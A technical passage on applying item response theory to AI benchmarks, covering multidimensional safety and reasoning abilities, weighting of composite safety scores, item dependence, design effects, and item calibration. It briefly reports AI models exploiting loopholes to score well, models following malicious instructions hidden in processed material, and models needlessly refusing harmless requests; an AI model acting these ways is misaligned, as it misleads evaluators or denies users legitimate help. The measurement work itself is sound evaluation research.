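σ is again the logistic function, and dᵢ sets the item's overall difficulty. If an item has a discrimination of 0.2 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, one more unit of safety multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.2, and one more unit of reasoning multiplies them by about 4.5. A bifactor model is a special case with one general ability and several narrower ones.

In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the research institute Ai2 fitted a multidimensional model to the answers of 100 open-weight AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six testing general reasoning and ten testing safety. Ai2 reports that the method found two main dimensions, which match safety and general reasoning, without any information about what each benchmark was meant to test. The same two dimensions appeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

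Most benchmarks correlated with the dimension they were meant to measure, but BBQ did not. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and only 0.06 with safety (in absolute value, because the direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary). One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires an AI model to keep track of who did what. A low score can therefore mean weak reasoning rather than prejudice.

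WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, had a correlation of −0.89 with the reasoning dimension. It counts a lack of such knowledge as safe, so AI models get worse safety scores as they become more capable. XSTest correlated with both the reasoning dimension (0.46) and the safety dimension (0.53).

These results matter for HELM Safety, which gives BBQ a fifth of the weight. The effect is small among the six AI models in the table above because their BBQ scores lie between 0.93 and 0.99. It would be larger if the comparison included weaker AI models.

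The dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 found one safety dimension where *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found two or three, but Ai2's suite has no truthfulness benchmark and relatively few harmless prompts. The AI models in Ai2's analysis also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

A single benchmark, like a suite, can measure different things. Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than its other items. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench more closely, using 81 AI models from HELM Safety. They compared statistical models that had one ability with models that had separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests.

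The statistical model predicted held-out answers better with three abilities than with one. It gave the actual result a typical probability (geometric mean) of 77%, compared with 72% for the best one-ability model. The copyright ability correlated with the other two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what an AI model memorized in training rather than on whether it recognizes a request as harmful.

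Without the copyright items, separate abilities had a much smaller advantage, 76% against 75%. Direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79. For many purposes, an evaluator could reasonably average those two and report copyright separately.

### A narrow interval around an unclear quantity

The composite's error variance, wᵀΣw, does not depend on whether the abilities have anything in common. An equal-weight average of eight unrelated abilities, each estimated with an independent standard error of 0.2, has a standard error of about 0.07. Adding another unrelated benchmark can narrow the interval further.

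Grok-4's average on HELM Safety, for example, has a standard error of at most about 0.008 if the prompts are independent, based on the number of prompts in each benchmark. The 95% interval is roughly 0.82 to 0.85, which is narrow enough to distinguish Grok-4 from most of the other AI models in the table. But a company can learn almost nothing from the average about how Grok-4 would respond to harmful requests, because many different combinations of benchmark scores give the same average. More prompts would narrow the interval without making the average more useful to that company.

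The choice of weights is a separate problem because it can change which model ranks first. Suppose AI model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Y refuses 85% and answers 90%. With equal weights, Y leads by 0.875 to 0.825. X leads if refusing harmful requests gets more than two-thirds of the weight, which treats one percentage point of harmful compliance as worse than two points of needless refusal.

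If each of these percentages has an independent standard error of two points, the probability that Y has the higher composite is about 99% with equal weights and about 4% with 80% of the weight on harmful requests. Two evaluators who agree on the data and the statistical assumptions could therefore reach opposite conclusions with high confidence. If they knew that the ranking changes when harmful requests get two-thirds of the weight, they could argue about whether the right weight is above or below that.

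A statistical model can supply weights, but only for statistical goals. Weighting by precision favors benchmarks with many items. Weighting to spread AI models out as far as possible favors benchmarks on which they differ most, and may give a negative weight to answering harmless requests. Neither method measures how bad it is for an AI model to help with a phishing email compared with refusing a nurse's question about drug doses. That comparison is a value judgment, which a children's education company and a cybersecurity firm may make differently.

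Equal weights are a value judgment too. For example, including both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench nearly doubles the weight on one kind of refusal.

The choice of scale also changes how much each benchmark counts toward a composite score. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate ability on each of six safety benchmarks. On AnthropicRedTeam, AI models that responded safely to 95.7% and 99.9% of items could differ by nearly five units of ability. That difference barely affects an average of percentages but could outweigh the other benchmarks in an average of abilities. The less safe model gives about 43 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts and the safer one gives about one. Neither average is neutral, because how much this gap matters depends on the harm.

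A weighted sum also lets good results on one benchmark make up for bad results on another. An evaluator who thinks no amount of truthfulness can compensate for helping with chemical weapons should not combine scores for the two in a weighted sum.

### The case for a single number

There is a good mathematical argument for summarizing capability with a single number. If two standardized abilities have correlation r, their equal-weight average has correlation √((1 + r)/2) with each. At r = 0.9 this is 0.97, so shifting weight from one ability to the other hardly changes the ranking.

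Capability benchmarks come fairly close to this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 AI models on ten benchmarks, all of which loaded highly on it in the same direction. That suggests that two typical benchmarks correlate at around 0.75 with each other and at about 0.94 with their average. For refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with r = −0.7, each score's correlation with the average is 0.39, and the choice of weights largely determines the ranking.

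Defenders of a single safety score can also point out that people eventually have to choose an AI model. If evaluators don't publish weights, buyers and regulators will apply their own, probably without noticing. Kaiyom and colleagues wanted a standard suite partly because developers reported narrow and idiosyncratic sets of safety results. A fixed composite makes it harder to hide a bad result. Even critics accept some uses of composites. Stewart and colleagues grant that a composite can rank overall safety, and Ai2 found that a benchmark's plain average ranked AI models on held-out items slightly better than BenchMIRT did.

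These are good reasons to publish a fixed set of results and disclose the weights, but weaker reasons to publish only the average. Publishing every score from a fixed set of benchmarks already prevents selective reporting, and a buyer who needs one number can calculate it with weights that suit their purpose.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a leaderboard for risks to national security and public safety, reports two numbers for each AI model. One measures how much harmful content the model produces, and the other measures how often it refuses harmless requests that Scale AI paired with the harmful ones. The leaderboard ranks models by the first number alone, which gives the second no weight, but readers who disagree with that choice can use both numbers to make their own ranking.

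Separate results matter more when different AI models lead on different risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of exploiting loopholes to score well on a task, at 0.8%. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, which succeeded 2.3% of the time. A company whose model reads emails from strangers should care more about the second result, and one that leaves a model to write and test code should probably care more about the first.

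## Conditional independence of items and the cost when it fails

Every standard error for θ so far has assumed that items are conditionally independent given θ, since the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the separate marks. When items are still related given θ, this multiplication counts some evidence twice, and the posterior is too narrow.

For n items with marks x₁ to xₙ, the assumption is

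P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

Conditional independence means that among AI models with the same ability θ, passing one item is unrelated to passing another. If each of two items has a 70% chance of a pass at some θ, then 49% of the AI models at that θ should pass both. If 60% pass both, the items have something in common besides θ, and their residual correlation is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.21, or about 0.52. Across AI models of differing ability, marks on two maths items usually correlate strongly, because strong models pass both and weak ones fail both. That correlation is consistent with the assumption and is used to estimate ability.

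### What makes items depend on each other

Items can depend on each other because they share a passage or a maths template, as in the earlier examples, or because they need the same narrow skill, such as balancing chemical equations. In *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, Luo (2018) lists the problems that earlier research found when analysts ignored this dependence: biased item parameters, overstated reliability, errors in linking tests, and test-takers placed in the wrong performance category.

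Steps of one task can be even more dependent. If an evaluator marks an agent at five checkpoints, and the agent can reach each one only after passing the one before, then an agent that fails the second checkpoint also fails the last three. The simplest fix is to treat the task as one item scored from 0 to 5, but this loses the separate difficulty of each step.

The way an AI model answers can also create dependence between items with unrelated content. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. An AI model called BgGPT passed all 122 items whose correct answer is "Yes" and failed all 128 whose correct answer is "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. The data show only whether each answer was correct, but a model that gave the same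 answer every time would get these results. A 2PL would treat them as 250 separate pieces of evidence about reasoning.

### Dependence and the number of abilities

Whether items are conditionally independent depends on what the analyst conditions on. In Chen and colleagues' model with several abilities, θ is a list of abilities, and the items need to be independent given the whole list. For example, HarmBench's copyright items are dependent given a single refusal ability, and a separate copyright ability accounts for much of that dependence.

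Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, show how an omitted ability turns into dependence. Suppose AI models also differ in some trait z, such as how well they follow formatting instructions, and z affects item i with strength cᵢ. If the analyst leaves z out, items i and j will have a residual covariance of

cᵢcⱼσ_z²

where σ_z² is the variance of z across AI models. (The covariance is between the continuous quantities that the statistical model assumes behind the marks.) It is positive if the trait helps on both items, negative if it helps on one and hurts on the other, and zero if either item is unaffected.

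An analyst can therefore remove almost any dependence between items by adding abilities to the model. But if every item had its own ability, the items would no longer measure anything in common. How many abilities to add depends partly on the purpose. Someone measuring reading would treat a knack for one passage about glaciers as noise. Someone ranking general ability may also treat a lasting strength in chemistry as noise, while a chemical company may want to measure exactly that strength.

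### The design effect

The cost of leaving dependence in the data follows from the slope of the log-likelihood, which statisticians call the *score function* (it has nothing to do with a benchmark score). For the 2PL it is

S(θ) = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ)

At the true θ, S averages zero over repeated tests. Write Iᵢ for the information of item i, aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), and ρᵢⱼ for the residual correlation between items i and j. The variance of the sum is then

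Var(S) = Σ Iᵢ + Σ ρᵢⱼ√(IᵢIⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. The first sum is the Fisher information I(θ), and under conditional independence the second is zero.

Near the true θ, the slope falls by about I(θ) for each unit of ability. The maximum likelihood estimate is where the slope reaches zero, so its error is about S/I(θ) and its variance is about Var(S)/I(θ)². When items are independent, Var(S) equals I(θ), which gives the usual formula for the variance, 1/I(θ).

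Now suppose that all n items carry equal information and that ρ is their average residual correlation. Each item has n − 1 partners, so Var(S) = I(θ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and

Var(θ̂) ≈ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/I(θ)

where θ̂ is the estimate. The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the number of *effective items*, meaning how many independent items would determine θ equally well.

The AI model that passed 70 of 100 identical items has an estimated ability of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22. If ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 and the standard error rises to 0.31. The 95% interval for expected accuracy widens from 0.60–0.78 to 0.56–0.81, and the 100 items provide about as much information as 50 conditionally independent ones.

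An average residual correlation of 0.01 can matter because 100 items form 4,950 pairs. The average also doesn't show how the dependence is distributed. For example, 20 passages with five questions each would produce this average if questions on the same passage had a residual correlation of about 0.25 and all other pairs had none.

As n grows, the number of effective items approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.01, 1,000 items are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and 10,000 are equivalent to 99. This ceiling applies only if the average correlation ρ stays the same as the benchmark grows, which is roughly what happens when new questions keep covering the same topics or using the same templates. If every five new questions come with a new passage, ρ falls as n rises. The design effect then stays near 2, and 1,000 items are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. Spending on new passages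 therefore adds more effective items than spending the same amount on more questions about old passages.

The equal-information simplification is usually false, but its effect is moderate. In the earlier test with half the items at b = −2 and half at b = 2, the easy items carried almost no information about an AI model that passed 70 items. If every pair of items has a residual correlation of 0.01, the design effect for that test is 1.77, whereas the simplification gives 1.99. The simplification can also understate the design effect when the most informative items are the most closely related, because the plain average of the correlations is then lower than the correlations among those items.

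Negative correlations between items can offset positive ones in the total score. If half of a group of AI models always answered "Yes" on Web of Lies and the other half always answered "No", two items with the same correct answer would have a correlation of 1, and two with different answers −1. The average correlation would be about −0.003, and every AI model would get either 122 or 128 of the 250 items right. The total would vary less than it would with coin flips, although none of these AI models can do the task. Their bias toward one answer barely affects the total because the answer key is nearly balanced. If 200 of the 250 correct answers were "Yes", half of the AI models would score 80% and the other half 20%.

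### One judge for many items

When a language model grades the answers, its leniency affects every item it grades. Suppose such judges vary in leniency with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, so that a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average raises a pass rate from 70% to 76%. If one randomly chosen judge grades all 100 items in the example, the variance of θ̂ is 1/21 + 0.3², and the standard error is 0.37 instead of 0.22. Adding items shrinks only the first term, so the standard error stays above 0.30 however many items the judge grades.

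This is the same design effect in another form. For items with a = 1 and a pass rate of P, shared leniency creates a residual correlation of roughly P(1 − P) times the variance of leniency, here 0.21 × 0.09, or about 0.019. The effective number of items therefore cannot exceed about 1/0.019, or 53.

Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges with independent leniency each grade a third of the items, the standard error falls to 0.28. If their leniencies have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the judges learned from similar data, it is 0.33. The ceiling formula also applies to judges, so even an unlimited panel with that correlation is equivalent to only 1/0.5 = 2 independent judges.

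If a judge is equally lenient toward every AI model, the leniency cancels when an evaluator compares two of them. It still affects absolute claims, such as that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests. Leniency doesn't cancel in the comparison if the judge is more lenient toward one model's writing style than the other's.

### How large is ρ in practice?

In July 2026, a researcher on a short fellowship project tried to measure ρ on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems, using the answers of 70 AI models to about 1,000 items. The measured design effect grew roughly linearly with the number of items, as the formula predicts. The slope is one estimate of ρ, and the researcher calculated three more from the residuals (the differences between actual marks and predicted chances). The last column below applies the formula to each estimate.

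| Method | Estimate of ρ | What 1,000 items are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual correlation, with a mistaken bias correction | 0.0391 | 25 |
| The same, with the bias calibrated on data | 0.0019 | 345 |
| The same, with pairs weighted by information | 0.0013 | 435 |
| Slope of the measured design effect | 0.0008 | 556 |

The first estimate was wrong because its bias correction used the number of AI models instead of the number of items. The other three still differ by more than a factor of two. They imply that the usual standard error for θ on 1,000 items is too small by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

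The researcher hoped to estimate ρ from only 200 items, because expert-written items are expensive and it would help to know early when adding more stops being useful. But the estimate from 200 items was 0.0015 ± 0.0010, which was too imprecise, since 1,000 items might be equivalent to anywhere from about 290 to 670 independent items. With 800 items the error fell to 0.00025, but by then most of the benchmark already exists.

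The exercise is informal. Its author called the write-up messy, worked out much of the derivation with Claude's help, and described the equal-information assumption as completely false. I would not apply the 0.0008 figure to another benchmark. The exercise is more useful for showing that a ρ too small to notice can remove almost half the value of 1,000 items, and that such a ρ is hard to estimate.

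### Yen's Q3 and why its average misleads

The standard check for dependence is *Q3*, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. The analyst fits the item response model, calculates each AI model's residual on each item,

dᵢ = xᵢ − Pᵢ(θ̂)

and correlates the residuals of two items across AI models. A high Q3 means that AI models which do better than expected on one item also tend to do better than expected on the other.

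Q3 has a bias because θ̂ comes from the same answers as the residuals. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value at which the residuals, weighted by discrimination, sum to zero. If all discriminations are equal, every AI model's residuals sum to exactly zero, so doing better than expected on some items requires doing worse on others. If the residuals also have equal variances, the variance of their sum is proportional to 1 + (n − 1) times the average Q3. That variance has to be zero, so the average Q3 is

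−1/(n − 1)

This is true however strong the average dependence is. If something raises an AI model's marks on all items, θ̂ rises too, and the residuals do not show the dependence. Q3 can reveal pairs of items that are more closely related than the rest, and analysts often subtract the average Q3 to make these pairs easier to see (*adjusted Q3*). The average Q3 is a poor estimate of the ρ in the design effect.

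*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports Q3 for five benchmarks and concludes from averages near zero that conditional independence holds reasonably well. The paper attributes the higher values to a small subset of item pairs that probably share templates or overlap in topic. The last column below shows what the averages would mean if they were true residual correlations.

| Benchmark | Items | Average Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Design effect if the average were the true ρ |
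|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 23 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 7.9 |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 10 |

Even an average residual correlation near zero can therefore greatly increase the variance of θ̂ on a long benchmark. With 1,000 items, a true average of 0.002 would triple the variance. The average would be 0.002 if only 1% of item pairs had a residual correlation of 0.20 and the rest had none.

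The design effects in the table aren't estimates, though, because of the bias. Under the simple formula, the bias for GSM8K is about −0.001 if the pairs come from the whole benchmark. The researchers calibrated the items in separate subsets, with about 109 items each for GSM8K, and the bias would be about −0.009 for pairs within one subset. Both values are large compared with an average of 0.002. The formula is also only approximate here because the paper uses a 3PL with unequal discriminations. We therefore can't conclude from the reported averages either that dependence is harmless or that it triples the variance.

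The paper's adaptive tests are short, so dependence between items affects their standard errors less. On HellaSwag, one version needs 41 items on average. Even if ρ were 0.004, the standard error would be only about 8% too small, provided that the procedure for choosing informative items doesn't tend to pick related ones. The same ρ would understate the standard error much more on a long benchmark scored in full.

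### Correlation across AI models and dependence within one

Q3 and the Omni-MATH estimates both come from correlations across AI models, but the design effect is supposed to describe the error for one AI model. The two can be quite different.

Suppose an AI model's ability θ implies a 70% chance of answering each item in a science test correctly, but its actual chance is 90% on chemistry items and 50% on physics items. If an evaluator reruns the test many times, this model's results on two chemistry items are independent, each correct about 90% of the time, so their correlation is zero. Now suppose half of the AI models at the same θ have this profile and half have the reverse. Across these models, two chemistry items have a residual correlation of 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19.

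This AI model's strength in chemistry and weakness in the other subject cancel on a test with equal parts of both. On a chemistry-only test, its estimate settles near θ = 2.20 instead of 0.85, and more runs make the wrong value look more certain. With a correlation of ρ = 0.19 across AI models, even a very long chemistry test measures general science ability only about as precisely as five independent items would.

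If a search tool fails for part of a run, the items that need it fail together. This dependence would show up in repeated runs of the same AI model, but it might not show up in a single run from each of many AI models unless the tool happened to fail on the same items for several of them.

Educational statisticians have long interpreted θ in two ways, which lead to a similar distinction. Chen and colleagues describe a "stochastic subject" view, in which each test-taker's ability is a fixed unknown, and a "random sampling" view, in which abilities are draws from a population. Applying a correlation across AI models to a single model extends the second view, because it treats that model's lasting quirks as a random draw too. The Omni-MATH exercise compares this assumption to measuring an AI model that turns into a different one every time somebody uses it.

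If an evaluator only wants accuracy on the fixed set of items, the correlation across AI models is irrelevant, because a model's lasting quirks count as error only when the score supports a claim about a wider ability. Even then, the average size of these quirks may be wrong for a particular model. A model trained mainly on chemistry, for example, will have a much larger error than a typical one. The correlations also depend on which models the analyst includes, since many are closely related.

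### Giving each group of items its own effect

If the analyst knows which items belong together, the most direct repair is a *testlet model*. A testlet is a group of related items, such as the questions on one passage. In the version that Luo studied, the 2PL becomes

P = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ − γ_d))

where γ_d is the AI model's own deviation on group d. Given θ and all the γs, the items are conditionally independent again. The analyst estimates the variance of γ, which measures how strong the dependence is, and the posterior for θ widens because the γs are themselves uncertain. For items with a = 1 and a pass rate of about 70%, variances from 0.25 to 1, the range in Luo's simulations, correspond to residual correlations between roughly 0.05 and 0.2 within a group.

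A bifactor model is more flexible than the testlet model because it gives each item separate discriminations for the general ability and its group's ability, whereas the testlet model keeps the two in a fixed proportion. This helps if some questions barely depend on the passage and others depend on it heavily.

Both models require the item groups to be specified in advance, and both need many test-takers. Luo simulated 500 to 2,000 people answering 30 items in six groups of five. Three estimation methods recovered the item parameters about equally well, but some runs failed to converge when the sample and the group effect were both small. Most AI evaluations include far fewer than 500 AI models. The bifactor model needs even more data because it has an extra parameter for every item.

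One exception is the Open LLM Leaderboard. *AI Cartography*, by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, uses over 4,000 of its entries to compare six possible structures for six benchmarks. These include a single ability, six unrelated abilities, and a bifactor model with a general ability plus one for each benchmark. The researchers preferred the bifactor model, which fit better than every simpler structure in every resample. They also measured how reliably each model gave passes a higher probability than failures on held-out answers. The bifactor model scored 0.95 and the single-ability model about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. But the model with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, so the evidence for a general ability comes more from how the benchmarks correlate than from prediction.

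Allowing the group abilities in the bifactor model to correlate with each other improved its fit to the observed correlations but lowered its score on held-out answers to 0.77. Flexible structures also still fit well after the researchers shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, so a good fit is weak evidence that an analyst has found the right groups.

Fitting every item at once would also have taken too much computation, so the researchers drew small sets of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times. They warn that, in human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general ability and absorb dependence between items. Nobody has established whether the same happens with AI models.

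### Finding groups with a latent space model

A latent space model doesn't need to know the groups beforehand. It places AI models and items on a map and lowers the chance of a pass as the distance between them grows. Luo and colleagues use

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ_m + βᵢ − ‖z_m − wᵢ‖

where βᵢ is how easy item i is, z_m and wᵢ are the positions of the AI model and the item on a two-dimensional map, and the last term is the distance between them. Items close together on the map suit the same AI models.

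They fitted this to the answers of 1,348 AI models on 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items. Within many tasks, items with the same correct answer grouped together. The grouping was strongest for yes-or-no questions and much weaker for questions with lettered options. In a separate experiment that added three benchmarks, the grouping was stronger when the evaluator scored the option labels than when it scored the option text, even though the prompt was the same. So part of the dependence came from the scoring procedure.

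The map also improves prediction. In a sample of 100 AI models, Luo and colleagues hid some of the marks and predicted them using effects for each combination of task and correct answer, with and without the map. Adding the map raised the geometric mean probability of the actual mark from about 70% to 72%, with an improvement in all ten repetitions. The gain is modest, but it shows that some of the dependence was unrelated to the answer key.

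Removing a source of dependence can change rankings a lot. Luo and colleagues added a term for how much better or worse each AI model does depending on which answer is correct. A version of Phi and a version of DeepSeek differed by only 14 passes out of 5,761. Without the answer term, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

The separate experiment suggests caution in treating the adjusted ranking as fairer. In that experiment, rankings of 17 AI models from scoring labels had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings from scoring the option text without labels. After adjustment for label effects, the correlation fell to 0.88. Removing only a bias towards certain labels would be expected to improve the agreement. An answer effect can also include real differences in content between items, which are then removed along with it.

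Another technical drawback of the method is that its fitting procedure can reach different solutions from different starting points and isn't guaranteed to find the best one. When Luo and colleagues ran checks from nearby starting points, the main rankings barely changed, but some finer details did.

### Testing pairs for leftover dependence

A *score test* checks pairs of items without fitting a new statistical model for each pair. The analyst fits the model with every residual covariance fixed at zero, and then calculates how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if one of them could vary. The test statistic is

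U²/J

where U is that slope and J is the information about the covariance after allowing for the other parameters. If the covariance is really zero, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The ratio U/J also estimates how large the missing covariance is and in which direction.

Using these tests, *AI Cartography* found dependence that persisted under all six structures, including the best-fitting ones. This seems to contradict the reassuring conclusion of *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, but the two papers cover different benchmarks. They also address somewhat different questions, since a few pairs can remain related even when the average across pairs is near zero.

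A score test takes little computation for one pair of items, but a benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs. At the 5% level, about 25,000 of them would look dependent by chance alone. With thousands of AI models, even trivial correlations become statistically significant, so the estimated size of a correlation matters more than the test result. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues look for patterns that recur across their resamples, which guards against patterns that arise from a single selection of items.

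The test also doesn't show why two items are dependent. They may be near-copies, or the same formatting habit may raise scores on both. The analyst has to read them and decide whether to drop one, merge them or add an ability to the model. The standard error of θ stays wrong until the analyst makes that change.

### Resampling whole groups

An evaluator who only needs a valid interval doesn't have to model the dependence between items. They can, for example, resample whole passages or templates, as Qiu did for accuracy, and re-estimate θ each time. The spread of the estimates then reflects the dependence within groups.

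There is also a formula, the counterpart for θ of the clustered standard error for accuracy. Let S_d be the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) over the items in group d, evaluated at the estimated ability. The standard error is approximately

√(Σ S_d²)/I(θ)

Suppose the 100 items come from 20 passages of five, and the model passes every question on 14 passages and fails every one on the other six. It still scores 70%. S_d is 1.5 for each passed passage and −3.5 for each failed one, so the squares sum to 105 and the standard error is √105/21, or 0.49. This equals the standard error from 20 independent items, because each passage gave only one piece of information.

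This calculation uses only the AI model's own answers, so it doesn't need hundreds of other AI models or an average correlation that may not suit this one. It does need existing item parameters, and if dependence has biased those, the wider interval will be centred on a biased estimate. It also needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu's intervals for accuracy were still too narrow with ten templates, and intervals for θ are likely to have the same problem.

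A resampling interval includes only the uncertainty from what the analyst resamples. Luo and colleagues, for example, estimated the difference in answer grouping between scoring labels and scoring text at 0.063, with an interval from 0.037 to 0.095. They resampled 27 blocks of items but kept the fitted maps fixed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the maps. Refitting the maps in each of the 10,000 draws would have included it but taken much more computation. Similarly, if one judge graded all the passages, resampling them doesn't account for that judge's errors. To assess those errors, the evaluator needs other judges or a set of answers that people have marked.

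## Calibrating items with few and related models

So far, we have calculated standard errors for θ as if each item's difficulty and discrimination were known. In practice, analysts estimate these item parameters from the answers of a group of AI models, a step called *item calibration*. Human tests are often calibrated on thousands of test-takers, but AI benchmarks have tens or hundreds of models, many from the same family, so their item parameters are much less certain.

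### How many AI models an item needs

Calibration turns the earlier problem around. Many items determine one AI model's ability, and many AI models determine one item's parameters. If the analyst knew the abilities θ_m, the information about the two parameters would be

- a² Σ P_m(1 − P_m) for the difficulty b
- Σ (θ_m − b)² P_m(1 − P_m) for the discrimination a

where both sums run over the AI models. Models close to the item's difficulty are the most informative about b. They are useless for a, because at θ = b the chance of passing is one half whatever the discrimination.

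The table applies these formulas to an item with a = 1 and b = 0, calibrated on AI models whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution.

| AI models | Standard error of b | Standard error of a |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat the AI models' abilities as known. Even under that assumption, with 100 models the 95% interval for an item's discrimination, a, runs from about 0.48 to 1.52. The item's Fisher information at its own difficulty is proportional to a², so it is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

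Running the same AI models again doesn't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries reduce noise in a model's answers but don't create new test-takers. Collecting answers from new AI models also takes much more computing time than fitting the item response models. Dhar and colleagues used about 280 GPU hours to test roughly 100 AI models on two translated benchmarks, and less than one CPU hour to fit all their item response models.

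### Related models count for less

The formulas also assume that AI models' answers to an item are independent, given their abilities and the item's parameters. Models that share training data or derive from the same earlier model may fail the same items for the same reasons, which would violate this assumption.

The design effect from the previous section applies here too, with models in place of items. Suppose 100 models come from ten families of ten, and answers to an item have a residual correlation of 0.3 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 models provide about as much information as 27 unrelated ones. The standard error of b rises from 0.22 to 0.42.

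The models used for calibration can be closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrates MMLU on 1,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which include only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper treats this redundancy as harmless for item parameters because there are so many entries, but it is harmless only if related models' residuals are nearly independent. If all the models in each combination gave identical answers, the standard error of b would be about 0.31 instead of 0.07.

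### From uncertain items to uncertain abilities

An interval that treats a and b as known leaves out part of the variance of θ. The full variance is

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | a, b)] + Var(E[θ | a, b])

The first term is the average variance with the item parameters held fixed. The second measures how much the estimate of θ varies across plausible values of the item parameters. Treating a and b as known sets the second term to zero. Takayama and Shimizu call the resulting standard errors "fixed-item" and note that they omit uncertainty in the item estimates.

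How much this omission matters depends on whether the errors are shared between items. The AI model that passed 70 of 100 identical items had a fixed-item standard error of 0.22. If every difficulty has an independent error of 0.22, the estimate of θ moves by the average of 100 such errors, which is about 0.02 and therefore negligible.

Suppose the calibration used the ten families above, so each difficulty has an error of 0.42. Families also tend to be good or bad at whole topics, which correlates the errors. If one family had extra training in chemistry, for example, all the chemistry items would look a little too easy. With a correlation of 0.2 between the difficulty errors, the second term is about 0.037, compared with 0.048 for the first. The standard error of θ becomes 0.29, a third larger than the fixed-item figure. Longer tests of the same kind don't remove the shared part of the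 difficulty errors, which keeps the standard error above 0.19.

Much of this error cancels when an evaluator compares two AI models on the same items. It matters more when the models are tested on different items, which is when the evaluator most needs an item response model.

A *joint posterior* can include both terms. The analyst puts priors on the abilities and the item parameters, estimates them together, and then draws, say, 1,000 sets of values from the posterior. Each set has one plausible ability for every AI model and one plausible a and b for every item. The spread of θ over the draws includes the uncertainty about the items. To score a new AI model, the analyst can calculate its posterior for θ under each draw of the item parameters and pool the results.

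But an ordinary joint model treats all AI models as independent. In the example, it would give each difficulty an error of about 0.22 rather than 0.42 and miss most of the widening. The analyst has to either add an effect for each family on each item or topic, or resample whole families, recalibrating the items and re-estimating θ each time. Both methods need a reasonable number of families.

### Items that look better than they are

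Errors in discrimination estimates matter more for short tests, because evaluators often choose the items with the highest estimates. Some of those estimates are high only by chance in the calibration group.

When an item is calibrated on only a few AI models, chance can produce absurd parameter estimates. If the three strongest of six models pass an item and the three weakest fail it, the likelihood keeps rising as the discrimination a grows, so a has no finite estimate. The difficulty also has no finite estimate if every model passes.

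*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measures how much of an item's apparent discrimination remains when it is estimated from a different set of models. The researchers randomly split their AI models in half and fitted the 2PL to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and calculated how much of it remained in the second, averaging over ten splits. They then repeated this with a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item intercept, which pull extreme estimates towards more typical values.

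| Benchmark | Prior on items | Discrimination retained | Standard error too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | No | 28% | 3.6 |
| AdvBench | Yes | 68% | 1.5 |
| HarmBench | No | 38% | 2.6 |
| HarmBench | Yes | 76% | 1.3 |

The last column gives a rough calculation for a test of the 25 selected items. The calculation applies to AI models near the items' difficulty and treats the second half's estimates as the truth. Without the priors, an evaluator would believe the AdvBench test was more than three times as precise as it was.

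Higher retention doesn't prove that a prior is good, because a prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would give 100% retention and erase the real differences. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that its priors left most of the item parameters unchanged, which suggests that they mainly corrected the extremes.

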